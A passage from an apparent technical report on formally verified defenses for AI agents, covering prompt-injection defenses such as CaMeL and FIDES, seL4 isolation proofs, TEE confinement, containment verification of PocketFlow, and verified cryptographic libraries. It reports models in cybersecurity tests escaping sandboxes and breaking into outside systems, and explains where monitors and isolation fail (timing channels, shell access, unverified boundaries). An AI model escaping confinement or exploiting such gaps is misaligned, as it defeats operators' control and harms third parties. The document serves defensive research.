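Turning the policies on stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. The fixed plan alone had already stopped most attacks. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 require a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never use, so only the other 47 really test the labels and policies. The fixed plan still failed twice on those 97, because the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely and the planning model wrote a program general enough to carry out whatever instructions the file contained.

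When a policy is too strict for a task, the agent can ask the user to approve an action the policy would otherwise block, but the guarantee then depends on the user's judgement. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* argues that frequent requests cause approval fatigue and that an attacker can try to deceive the user.

The fixed plan lowers task completion even without policies. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial tasks for several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Stronger models seem to lose less from having to plan before they see any data.

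Low attack success rates on a benchmark are weak evidence for any of these designs. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with it, and never with multi-CaMeL. But they also never succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it to block forbidden actions, because the argument from that design doesn't depend on how clever the hidden text is.

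### Other systems and their attackers

Costa and colleagues developed FIDES, another agent that labels data and checks policies before tool calls. Their attacker can alter data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can see the effects of some tool calls, but can't change the user's messages, the models or the tool descriptions. They show that FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data, and let g be the combined effect of the steps that the agent took. Then:

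> If d₁ and d₂ differ only in secret data, g(d₁) and g(d₂) also differ only in secret data.

FIDES stops an agent from copying a secret into a public place. It doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from which steps the agent took, from timing, or from the size of network packets. Costa and colleagues disclose these limits and explain that full noninterference would in effect forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading a secret. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark.

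FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. A policy may then let that answer influence important actions, because an attacker can communicate only one bit through it. But one bit is enough to give a false answer to "has the manager approved this invoice?"

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) trusts the model less than FIDES does. It assumes the language model may propose any tool call, whether because of an injection or its own mistake. It trusts the monitor, the descriptions of what each tool does, the functions that clean data, and whoever may grant exceptions. It excludes timing channels and faulty external tools. APPA can read untrusted data in a temporary branch that returns only a value from a fixed list, but the paper acknowledges that a malicious branch "can still select an allowed false value". In the paper's tests, APPA completed between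 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and none of 1,320 protected runs ended in a successful attack.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) allows for the user being malicious too. Its monitor handles policies that depend on unreliable tools, such as a classifier that detects confidential text. Suppose the classifier gives one message a 45% chance of being confidential and another a 25% chance. A monitor that blocks only messages above 50% would let both through. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they aren't. The paper's monitor calculates an upper limit on this chance that holds however the classifier's errors are related, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

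The limit depends on error rates that engineers measure on a test set. The threat model assumes that attackers can't affect those rates, even though it lets them influence the data that the agent receives. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state this assumption and suggest justifying it by running the classifier only on trusted inputs or by training it to resist manipulation, but they leave its validation out of scope. In Murray and van Oorschot's terms, the assumption is an attack-model expectation, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who can word a message so that the classifier misses it.

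## An operating system kernel proved to isolate programs

The monitors in CaMeL, FIDES and APPA are ordinary programs, so they can't enforce anything once an attacker controls the computer they run on. An agent that can run its own code may be able to gain that control. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that escaped from containers and virtual machines, two common ways of confining a program. It also cites an OpenAI report of several escapes during training.

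An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware and decides which memory, devices and processor time each program may use. It normally keeps programs apart, so a sandbox, which confines untrusted code, is only as reliable as the kernel underneath. Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual estimate of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, each has many thousands of bugs.

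seL4, which Heiser helped to create, has only about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It is a microkernel, meaning that file systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The small size is also what made a proof affordable, because the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification. A specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

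A program on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability for it, a token that names the object and lists the program's rights over it. The kernel stores these tokens itself, so programs cannot forge them. An operator who wants to run code written by an AI agent can give that code capabilities only for its own memory and for one channel to a supervising program. The code then cannot reach anything else on the machine. Whether this confinement holds against a determined attacker depends on several separate proofs.

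### Correctness, integrity and confidentiality

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel is functionally correct, meaning that its C code can do only what its specification permits. According to Heiser, the proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code. It rules out common bugs such as reading past the end of an array. But a kernel could be functionally correct and still let every program read every other program's memory, if its specification allowed that.

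Programmers may also expect behaviour from the kernel that nobody has proved. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that no proof yet connects the specification to the behaviour described in seL4's English reference manual. Verifying the supervising program in a sandbox would require that connection. It is hardest to prove for requests in which one program waits for another, and Sison's team had almost finished the proofs for a few such cases.

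Integrity is about what a program can change. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved that a program can alter only what its capabilities authorise, and that in a suitably configured system its authority never grows beyond the policy. Integrity doesn't restrict what a program can read, so a sandboxed agent might be unable to alter a file of passwords but still able to read it.

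Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, added a proof of confidentiality in 2013. They divide the system into partitions, each of which is a group of programs with its memory, and a policy states which partitions may send information to which others. Slightly simplified, the property is:

> If two system states agree on the scheduler and on every partition allowed to send information to partition p, including p itself, then after any number of steps they still agree on everything p can read.

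This is a form of noninterference in which the secrets are the contents of partitions that may not send information to p. The theorem assumes a strong attacker who controls every program that runs after the system starts, can make those programs cooperate, and knows the kernel's code and the whole configuration. That describes a hostile agent with its own code fairly well, except that the theorem leaves out the agent's ability to measure time precisely.

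The proofs don't cover every version of seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced in 2026 that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was complete. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs that the compiler translated the C code correctly for 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V, so on other processors the compiler must still be trusted. Heiser adds that the verification applies only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, which is not how most servers work.

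### The published assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the project's proofs. Most of them fit Murray and van Oorschot's three kinds, although the list doesn't sort them by who controls them.

| Assumption | Extent | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | about 340 lines on Arm | environmental |
| The boot code leaves the kernel in a correct initial state | about 1,200 lines | environmental |
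| Devices that access memory directly are absent or well behaved | every such device and its driver | environmental |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | processor and memory | domain hypothesis |
| Nobody has tampered with the hardware | whole machine | attack-model expectation |
| Managing the caches doesn't affect the kernel's behaviour | some assembly code, and the hardware | domain hypothesis |
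| Attackers can use only the information channels in the model | confidentiality proof only | attack-model expectation |

Assembly and boot code are closest to an environmental assumption because the developers control them, but an operator can't make them correct by changing a setting. Virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own view of memory, doesn't fit any of the three kinds. The team proved conditions under which the kernel's own use of it is safe, but people decided which conditions were needed, and the Foundation says readers have to trust that judgement.

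The assumption about devices matters most for AI. Direct memory access (DMA) lets devices such as graphics processors and fast network cards read and write memory without going through the main processor, so a misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel. The seL4 Foundation says the drivers of such devices must be verified for the proof to still hold. Many computers have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists this unit among the features that no verified configuration takes into account.

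The Foundation writes of its own assumption about information channels, "We know this not to be the case." Few projects in this report disclose a limit so bluntly. Readers have been less careful. Murray and van Oorschot found in February 2018 that Google listed more than 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", though some of those pages may have been denying the claim, as the project's own FAQ does.

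Faults do occur in the parts of the system that the proofs assume are correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixed a fault in cache handling that let a program with enough authority crash the whole system. The fault affected every earlier version on 32-bit Arm. Verified configurations were affected too, because the proofs assume that cache handling is correct. Four months earlier, Heiser had listed crashes among the problems that verification rules out. His article also states the main assumptions, but someone who read only the list of benefits would have been misled.

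For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations. They fixed more security problems there and in unverified configurations, and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of them. Klein had advised attackers and reviewers to look in the assumptions, and his advice was still sound some 17 years later.

### The leak of 2012

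The confidentiality proof was finished in November 2012. Murray and van Oorschot put the effort at 3.5 person-years, while the paper on the proof reports about 51 person-months, 23 of which went into making the specification more exact. The paper also describes a leak that the proof would not rule out. Someone might move seL4 to a new processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forget to clear them when switching between partitions. A program could then leave a message in a register for the next program, and the proof might still hold.

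Within a month of that passage being written, Anna Lyons found such a leak on ARMv6, the processor for which the team had verified seL4, rather than on a new one. Arm processors keep a small record, called the exclusive monitor, that helps programs update shared memory without interfering with one another. The kernel didn't clear this record when it switched between programs, so two programs that the policy kept apart could conceivably have used it to signal to each other.

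The theorem was still true. Its model of the processor contained the memory, the registers and the other state that the kernel uses, but no exclusive monitor, because the kernel never used it. The property compares pairs of states in the model, which can't differ in something that neither contains. The paper explicitly assumes that the hardware offers programs no source of information beyond those in the model, and this domain hypothesis had failed.

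The method can catch state missing from the specification only if the kernel uses it. If the kernel bases a decision on data that the specification leaves out, the specification has to describe the result as an unexplained choice between several possibilities. The confidentiality property forbids any such choice that a program can observe, so the proof fails and the team has to investigate. The team found several potential leaks this way and repaired the specification. A register that the kernel never reads doesn't affect its decisions, so the proof doesn't reveal it.

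Within months, the team began looking for other state of the same sort. They proved integrity and confidentiality properties about a much more detailed model of the Arm instruction set, which Fox and Myreen had checked against real processors. They later connected these results to the model of the kernel. Murray and van Oorschot think that a person reading the detailed model might also have found any missing state, but that the proof gave more confidence that nothing had been overlooked. As of 2018, the team had not published this work.

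The July release also fixed a similar fault, which became known in 2026. On Arm processors in hypervisor mode, which seL4 uses to run virtual machines, the kernel did not properly save and restore a register when switching between programs. A program with the privileges of a guest operating system could therefore overwrite a value that another was about to read. The fault again affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that switching works. It compromised integrity rather than confidentiality, and the Foundation rated its severity as medium.

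### What the confidentiality proof costs its users

An interrupt is a signal from a device, such as a network card, that makes the processor pause its current work and respond. During the proof, the team found that seL4 doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, which would let information pass between partitions. They added a condition to the theorem instead of rewriting the interrupt code. The theorem assumes that every interrupt except the kernel's own timer is switched off.

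Drivers then have to poll, which means repeatedly checking whether a device needs attention. The theorem also requires channels between partitions to stay in place for as long as the system runs, because removing one would send a signal to both ends. Both conditions are environmental assumptions.

Murray and colleagues argue that neither restriction is unusual, because kernels built for strict separation commonly work this way. Five years later, Murray and van Oorschot called the loss of interrupts "a severe deployment restriction for many". They describe a system whose components all come from trusted authors, and whose owner worries about accidental leaks through memory but doesn't mind a little information escaping through interrupts. To keep interrupts on and still rely on the rest of the theorem, the owner would need a version that covers isolation of memory alone. Such a version probably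 exists, but as of 2018 nobody had proved it.

The proof also required a change to the kernel. The original scheduler let one partition's activity affect when another ran, so the team added a scheduler that gives each partition fixed time slots. This closed a leak that the theorem covers, but it may have introduced a timing leak outside the theorem's scope. A program can overrun its slot while the kernel finishes handling a request, and the next partition can detect the delay if it can measure time. The 2013 paper discloses this and describes possible remedies, but leaves the choice open because each one reduces performance and the right balance depends on where the system is used.

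### Proving that timing reveals nothing

Programs with separate memory still share the processor's caches. One program's activity changes what the caches hold, which changes how long another program's next steps take. A confined agent could use these timing differences to pass secrets to a cooperating program on the same machine.

Time protection is a set of kernel features meant to close these channels. As Sison explains it, every part of the processor whose contents affect speed must either be divided between programs or be reset whenever the kernel switches between them. After a reset, the kernel must wait until a fixed moment before starting the next program, because the length of the reset could otherwise reveal what the previous program had been doing.

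Current processors make this difficult. A kernel can divide the larger caches by choosing where each program's data goes in memory, but only into fixed regions of equal size, which wastes memory. It can't divide the small caches and prediction tables inside each core, so it has to reset them when it switches programs. The x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested for a 2019 thesis had no instruction for resetting many of these parts, and some couldn't be switched off either, so some timing channels were impossible to close. On x86, resetting the smallest cache also meant emptying all the larger ones, which is too slow to do at every switch.

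Software workarounds exist but are hard to verify. For example, a kernel can load known data into a cache to push out whatever was there. To prove that this works, the team would need an accurate model of how each cache chooses what to discard, which Sison considers a lot to ask of manufacturers. An instruction that empties the cache requires less from them and is easier to reason about.

Sison's group has worked with ETH Zürich on a research platform called Cheshire. It is based on an open RISC-V processor and provides the hardware features that were missing. One instruction resets everything inside the core and then waits until a set time. The last-level cache can be split into parts of different sizes, and the kernel can empty each part separately.

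As of 2026, the group had defined the security property and was still working it into seL4's existing proofs. The finished theorem will hold only if the hardware provides these operations and they work as the manufacturer promises. It would not apply to the x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested, so someone running agents on similar machines would still have to assume that information can leak through timing.

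### Confidential computing and physical attackers

The confidentiality proof assumes a physically secure machine with trusted hardware. Confidential computing is meant for customers who rent computers from a cloud provider and can't check that assumption. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts its memory so that the machine's operating system can't read it. The processor also signs a statement of which software the area started with, and the customer can check this remotely.

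Airlock uses TEEs to confine AI agents. The agent runs in one protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and the agent can reach files and the network only through the supervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker may control the host operating system and everything in the agent's machine, including its kernel. Their threat model excludes physical attacks, failures of the hardware or its firmware, denial of service, and misuse of online services that the policy allows. They acknowledge that an agent and a malicious host could still communicate through timing or shared hardware.

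Abdollahi and colleagues claim guarantees but support them with a written argument, not a machine-checked proof. They aim to keep the trusted base small, and the agent sees only a narrow interface. But the supervisor's machine runs Linux, and all of the machine's software has to withstand whatever the agent sends it. Heiser's estimate of bugs per line also applies to the Linux kernel.

The tests of Airlock provide little evidence about the hardware either. No commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so the team checked Airlock's functions on an emulator and its speed on a development board that imitates the protected area in software. Tasks took 7% longer on average than in an ordinary setup, or about 11% longer with a tamper-resistant log of the agent's actions. These results suggest that the design is practical, but the strength of its isolation still depends on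 an assumption about the processors.

KNOX is designed for a different user, a regulator who wants to examine a company's AI system before its release. The model runs in TEEs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor. The regulator receives signed evidence of what the system did, and the company doesn't have to reveal the model's weights. Duddu and colleagues treat the host's operating system as untrusted but exclude attacks that need physical access. They also say that KNOX doesn't eliminate side channels, and cite work that recovered an agent's task structure and tool calls from timing alone.

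Someone with access to a machine's DDR5 memory can use physical attacks such as TEE.fail to extract secrets from trusted execution environments (TEEs). Duddu and colleagues respond that KNOX's security properties would apply once manufacturers build defences against such attacks.

How much it matters that the threat model excludes physical access depends on who keeps the machine. Duddu and colleagues reject formally verified agents for this purpose because a regulator would have to trust the developer's proofs, and they want to allow for a malicious developer. If that developer runs KNOX in its own data centre, it has the physical access that the threat model excludes. A regulator could make the exclusion enforceable by requiring a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

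## An agent framework proved to block forbidden actions

Kernels and protected hardware confine programs, but they have no rules about which emails or payments an AI agent may send. Those rules are usually part of the agentic framework, the program that turns a language model's output into actions and carries them out. Moon and Varshney set out to prove that a framework never takes a forbidden action, whatever model it uses. As far as they know, nobody had formally verified an agentic framework before.

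The approach, called containment verification, treats the AI as an oracle, a black box that returns an action whenever the framework requests one. The oracle may return any action at any time, which verification researchers call "havoc" semantics, so the proof has to hold for the worst choice at every step. The proof therefore covers both an honest model misled by a hidden instruction and a model that is trying to cause harm. Unlike CaMeL, which needs a planning model that has seen only trusted text, containment verification assumes nothing about the model.

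The only restriction is that every action must belong to a fixed type. If the type allows "read the file at this path" and "call this tool", for example, the oracle can choose any path and any tool, in any order, but it can't return any other kind of action. Moon and Varshney wrote in their abstract for a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that the framework must enforce its policy for "every possible AI output". A later version of the abstract narrows this to every typed action value the AI can emit, which is what the proof covers. Language models output text, and unverified code has to convert that text into a typed action before the theorem applies.

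### The theorem and its two premises

The theorem concerns two models of the framework. The specification model is short and describes what a safe framework may do. The implementation model describes the real framework's main loop in more detail. Each model has a policy, a condition on every step that can refer to the action, the event that follows (such as reading a file), and the framework's state before and after.

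The theorem has two premises:

1. Whatever actions the oracle returns, every step of the specification model satisfies its policy.
2. The implementation model refines the specification model. This means that they start in matching states, and that for every step the implementation model takes on some action, the specification model has a matching step on the same action. If that matching step satisfies the specification model's policy, the original step must satisfy the implementation model's policy, Π.

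Suppose the AI returns the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, all from the set of possible actions, Act. The implementation model passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and emits an event eᵢ at each step. If both premises hold, then in every run

> ∀ a₀, a₁, a₂, … ∈ Act, ∀ i : Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

In words, whatever sequence of actions the AI returns, the framework emits only permitted events.

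The proof takes an arbitrary run of the implementation model and builds a matching run of the specification model, step by step, using the same actions. The first premise holds for every sequence of actions, so every step of the matching run is permitted. The last part of the second premise then implies that every step of the original run is also permitted. The proof uses no information about how the AI chose its actions.

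Rejecting an action also counts as a step, but it has no outside effect. A framework that rejected every action would therefore satisfy the theorem, which guarantees safety but not usefulness.

So far the result is about a model of the framework. A corollary extends it to the deployed system:

> If every outside effect of the deployed system corresponds to an event in the implementation model, then every outside effect satisfies Π, whatever AI is connected.

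Moon and Varshney call this condition "effect exclusivity" when it applies to a running program. It requires that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified loop.

They checked the theorem in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and followed the method of IronFleet, one of the three verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined. All the bugs in that study occurred where verified parts met something else, and containment verification could have bugs in the same kinds of places. Its trusted base consists of the policy, the correspondence between the two models, effect exclusivity, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that converts the AI's output into typed actions.

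### PocketFlow's three rules

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines of code. Developers using PocketFlow describe an agent as a graph in which each node does one job and returns a label. The framework runs a loop that follows the arrow with that label to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop.

The verified loop accepts four types of action, and its policy has three rules. The agent may read files only inside a workspace folder, may call only tools on an allowlist, and must stop after a set number of steps. Suppose the workspace is /project, the allowlist contains a web search and a calculator, and the limit is 50 steps.

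| Action the AI returns | Result |
|---|---|
| Read /project/notes.txt | Permitted |
| Read /home/passwords.txt | Rejected |
| Call the email tool | Rejected |
| Take another step after the 50th | Rejected |
| Search the web for the full text of notes.txt | Permitted |

The last action could leak a confidential file to a search company. The loop permits it because the rule depends only on which tool the AI calls, and web search is on the list. Containment verification allows policies about a tool's arguments, but somebody would have to write a rule that recognises confidential text, or track where each value came from, as CaMeL does. The proof covers a more powerful attacker than CaMeL's design does, but PocketFlow's policy is much simpler than one based on labels.

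The workspace rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent reads only files stored in the workspace. The proved property is only that every path the agent reads begins with the workspace's path. On most operating systems, a folder can contain a link to a file stored elsewhere. The link's path begins with /project, so reading through it satisfies the property unless something resolves the link first. Warlock.js' *Use a workspace*, a documentation page for another agent framework, describes a check that follows links before comparing paths. That check has not been proved, but it is closer to what most people would mean by staying inside a folder.

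Moon and Varshney state that the approach can't cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because these depend on what the AI's words mean. An agent in a verified framework can follow every rule and still lie to its user about what it found.

For deployment, Dafny translates the loop into Python, where a call to a function supplied by the developer replaces the oracle. Moon and Varshney ran the Python version on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. These tests are a useful check on the translation, which the proof assumes is correct.

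### Why a shell command would empty the guarantee

A shell is a program that runs commands given as text. Coding agents commonly use one to install software and run tests. Suppose a developer adds a fifth type of action to PocketFlow, "run this text in the shell", and a rule that permits it.

Dafny could verify the extended framework, and the theorem would have the same form. But a single permitted event would now cover reading any file on the computer, deleting it or sending it to a stranger. The workspace rule would still hold for every "read" action, but the AI could read files without one. If the rule also applied to files opened by shell commands, effect exclusivity would be false, because the shell opens those files without the loop emitting a "read" event.

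The policy could inspect the text of each command instead. Checking a file path is easy, but to check a shell command, the policy would have to predict what a program will do, and computability theory shows that no method can do this correctly for every program. A developer could permit only a short list of simple commands, but that amounts to replacing the shell with a few narrow actions.

An allowlisted tool that can run code, such as a Python interpreter, causes the same problem. Warlock.js warns that its rules for shell commands do not "contain what an allowed process does once it runs", and advises developers to run untrusted agents in a container or a virtual machine.

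Moon and Varshney make the same point about shells and conclude that developers should focus on designing narrow interfaces. They see this as an advantage because outsiders can read and dispute a list of permitted actions more easily than they can judge how a company trained its model. However, a narrow interface limits what the agent can do. The framework has only four types of action, and they leave larger frameworks, with dozens of types, to future work.

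### Effects that bypass the interface

Even with a narrow interface, the guarantee applies to the deployed system only if effect exclusivity holds. Moon and Varshney list many things that could violate it, including direct calls to Python functions, network access that the program already has, bugs in the software that runs it, flaws in the operating system kernel, and hardware faults. For example, the function that supplies the AI's actions is ordinary Python code, so it could open a file itself. The loop would then emit no event, and the theorem wouldn't cover the read. The implementation model also leaves out concurrent tasks and side channels such as timing.

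They name three sources of failure in a deployed system. The proof that the implementation model refines the specification model may fail, an outside effect may bypass the interface, or the policy may not capture what its author intended. Dafny detects only a failed proof. To detect the other two, a person or another tool must compare the theorem with the real system.

In Murray and van Oorschot's terms, effect exclusivity is partly an environmental assumption, because an operator can disconnect the network and remove other routes to the outside. It is also partly a domain hypothesis, because the operator has to believe that the software enforcing those restrictions has no exploitable flaws. GitHub describes a similar dependence in the documentation for its Agentic Workflows. It lists the firewall, the container software, the kernel and the hardware among the parts of the lowest layer, and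 warns that if this layer fails, "higher-level security guarantees may not hold". A kernel with a proof of isolation, such as seL4, would leave the operator with less to take on trust.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models taking cybersecurity tests had reached real systems belonging to other organisations. Nobody had formally verified the sandboxes, so the incidents don't contradict any proof. OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as highly isolated, with network access only to a service for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the models exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in that service, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic wrongly assumed that its tests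 were isolated. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told its models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left that access open. By September, Anthropic had counted four such incidents, involving seven test runs.

Wrongly assuming that a sandbox is isolated is the easier problem to prevent, because an operator can test whether the sandbox can reach the internet before using it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and acknowledges that it had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defence. Testing is less reliable against unknown vulnerabilities, as OpenAI's experience shows. A verified loop in front of the package service might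 not have helped either, because installing a package would have been a permitted action and the theorem does not cover what a permitted service does with a request.

This matters for Moon and Varshney's strongest claim, that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. They reason that the guarantee depends on whether the specification matches the running program, and that this is a property of ordinary code. They are right about the theorem, and connecting a more capable AI to the code doesn't by itself create new gaps. But a more capable AI is more likely to find existing gaps. OpenAI reports that a highly capable research model was the main driver of its incident, and that the models combined several unknown flaws.

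The paper's title refers to "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment", where alignment means that a model's behaviour matches what people intend. For typed actions, the guarantees do hold regardless of alignment. But if the surrounding software may contain flaws, the operator is still safer with a model that doesn't look for them. Moon and Varshney recommend combining their method with sandboxing, safety work on the model, and a review of the unverified code at the boundary, so they don't present the theorem as sufficient on its own.

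### A specification written by language models

Writing the two models, the policies and the correspondence between them takes expert work. Moon and Varshney automated it with a seven-phase pipeline in which two of Anthropic's Claude models read the agent's code, write the specification in Dafny, and repair the proof when it fails. The repair phase is allowed to change only the proof file.

A language model that can see the code might write a specification that merely describes whatever the code does, including its bugs. Such a specification is a tautology, and the code is certain to satisfy it. To prevent this, the step that writes the safety property sees only a description of the interface and a template for the property. A later step sees the code and builds the rest of the specification, but it can't weaken the property. They express this separation, which they call an information barrier,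 as

> MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0

where P is the property, I is the implementation, R is the interface description and template, and θ is the language model's weights. MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The equation means that for someone who already knows R and θ, seeing the code reveals nothing more about the property.

The condition on θ makes this weaker than it looks. PocketFlow's code has been public since 2024, so a language model may have learned some of it in training. That knowledge would be part of θ, and the equation would still hold. The barrier stops the model from reading the code during the task, but the model could still use what it learned in training.

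The pipeline then puts each specification through three checks, or gates:

1. Dafny must be able to read and type-check the specification within 30 seconds.
2. The pipeline removes most of the content of the proof, and verification must then fail. If a nearly empty proof still passed, the specification would be demanding almost nothing.
3. A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, and verification must fail again.

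Moon and Varshney tried the pipeline on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. They made four runs in all and compared results with and without the barrier. Every specification passed all three gates, and Dafny verified each path through the agents in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens than runs with it, because the model writing the property also had to read the code.

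For the file-reading agent, the barrier made little difference. The specification written without it included a few details from the code, such as an extra condition and comments citing particular lines, but it was not a tautology. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the barrier prevents tautologies.

The document agent exposed a different problem. Its code keeps a list of the documents it has read, `docs_read`, and should add only documents that appear in `allowed_docs`. The template had no fields for documents. Its closest match was a list of tool calls, `tool_calls`, paired with a list of permitted tools, `allowed_tools`, and the rule

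> for every entry t in tool_calls, t ∈ allowed_tools

With the barrier in place, the language model treated reading a document as a tool call. It added an entry to `tool_calls` for each read and required that entry to be in `allowed_tools`. The resulting rule restricted documents, but it used the names for tools. It protects the real agent only if `tool_calls` in the specification corresponds to `docs_read` in the code, and the proof assumes this correspondence as part of the trusted base.

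Without the barrier, the language model could distinguish documents from tool calls. It left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step, so the list was always empty. A rule about every entry in an empty list is true whatever `allowed_tools` contains. The proved property had therefore become vacuous, and would have held even if the agent had read documents that were not on its list.

Both versions passed all three gates. Two of the gates alter the proof to test whether its general structure is needed, which it was in both versions, but they don't test whether each safety rule ever has anything to apply to. A reviewer who saw only the verification and gate results could not have told the useful specification from the vacuous one.

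Moon and Varshney report this failure themselves and describe their gates as necessary but not sufficient. They propose adding a check before the final verification to confirm that each safety rule applies to at least one entry in some state the agent can reach. The vacuous specification would fail this check because `tool_calls` is empty in every reachable state.

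## Verified software libraries and the code around them

Almost every program, including agent frameworks, relies on libraries, collections of ready-made code for jobs such as encrypting messages or unpacking files. A flaw in one library can give an attacker a way into every program that uses it. In PocketFlow, such a flaw could also open a route to the outside that bypasses the verified loop.

AI has made such flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists 5,087 vulnerabilities that the company had found with its Claude models and disclosed to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. As far as the company knew, the projects had patched 629 of them, about one in eight. Attackers can search with AI too, so some researchers would rather prove that code has no flaws of a given kind than find and fix them one at a time. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a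 LessWrong forum post, argues that a proof leaves attackers only side channels and the differences between the specification and the real world.

Until recently, few libraries were worth the effort of a proof. Cryptographic libraries were an exception. Experts have been verifying them for about a decade, so the longest record of what goes wrong in verified libraries comes from cryptography.

### Bugs on both sides of the boundary

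libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, written in the programming language Rust. It includes ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers, and ML-DSA, a similar standard for digital signatures. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen's description of libcrux as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance".

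Every verified library has a verification boundary, the line between code covered by machine-checked proof and code trusted without proof. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) studied what happens when users can't tell where that line is. He reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a Cryspen library for encrypting messages to someone's public key. Nine are in unverified code, and four are in specifications or proofs that he counts as verified.

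One of the nine is a missing check in hpke-rs. In the key-agreement method X25519, each side combines its own private key with the other side's public key to get a shared secret. A few malformed public keys make this secret zero, whatever the private key, so software has to reject a zero result. hpke-rs didn't, so an attacker who supplied such a key could predict the keys protecting the session. A proof that the library does X25519's arithmetic correctly would not reveal this bug, because zero is the correct answer for those public keys.

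Another of the nine caused some messages to fail to decrypt in the post-quantum part of the Signal messaging system, because code that stood in for a processor-specific instruction gave different results on different processors.

The four bugs on the other side of the boundary are harder to classify. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, from Kobeissi's own company, explains three of them. (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen.) The simplest concerns rounding. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and shortens some of them to d bits to save space. To restore a shortened number y, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number:

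> Decompress(y) = ⌊(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and adding half the divisor first turns this into rounding to the nearest integer. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is the right number for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. Someone had apparently copied it from there. With d = 4, restoring 0 should give 0, but the specification gives 1,664/16 = 104. The specification and the standard disagree on every input at four of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses. At the fifth, d = 11, they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, although Symbolic Software says they disagree on all of them.

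The released Rust code used the correct formula, so this error put nobody's messages at risk. Nobody could have finished the proof, because the code and the specification give different answers. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that a finished proof would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The error survived from August 2024 because the project's build settings made the verifier, F*, accept the relevant proofs without checking them.

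The same settings hid another proof's false statement that every 12-bit number fits in a single bit. Cryspen's status page listed that module as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the file marked it "lax", meaning only lightly checked. The build also skipped the proof by default because the proof was slow to run.

libcrux therefore had one verification boundary in its documentation and another in its build. For at least three of the four bugs, Kobeissi's description of them as lying in verified code is right only by the documented boundary. By the other, they were in material that F* had never checked. This doesn't excuse the documentation, which is what a user would have relied on.

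### What the audit compares

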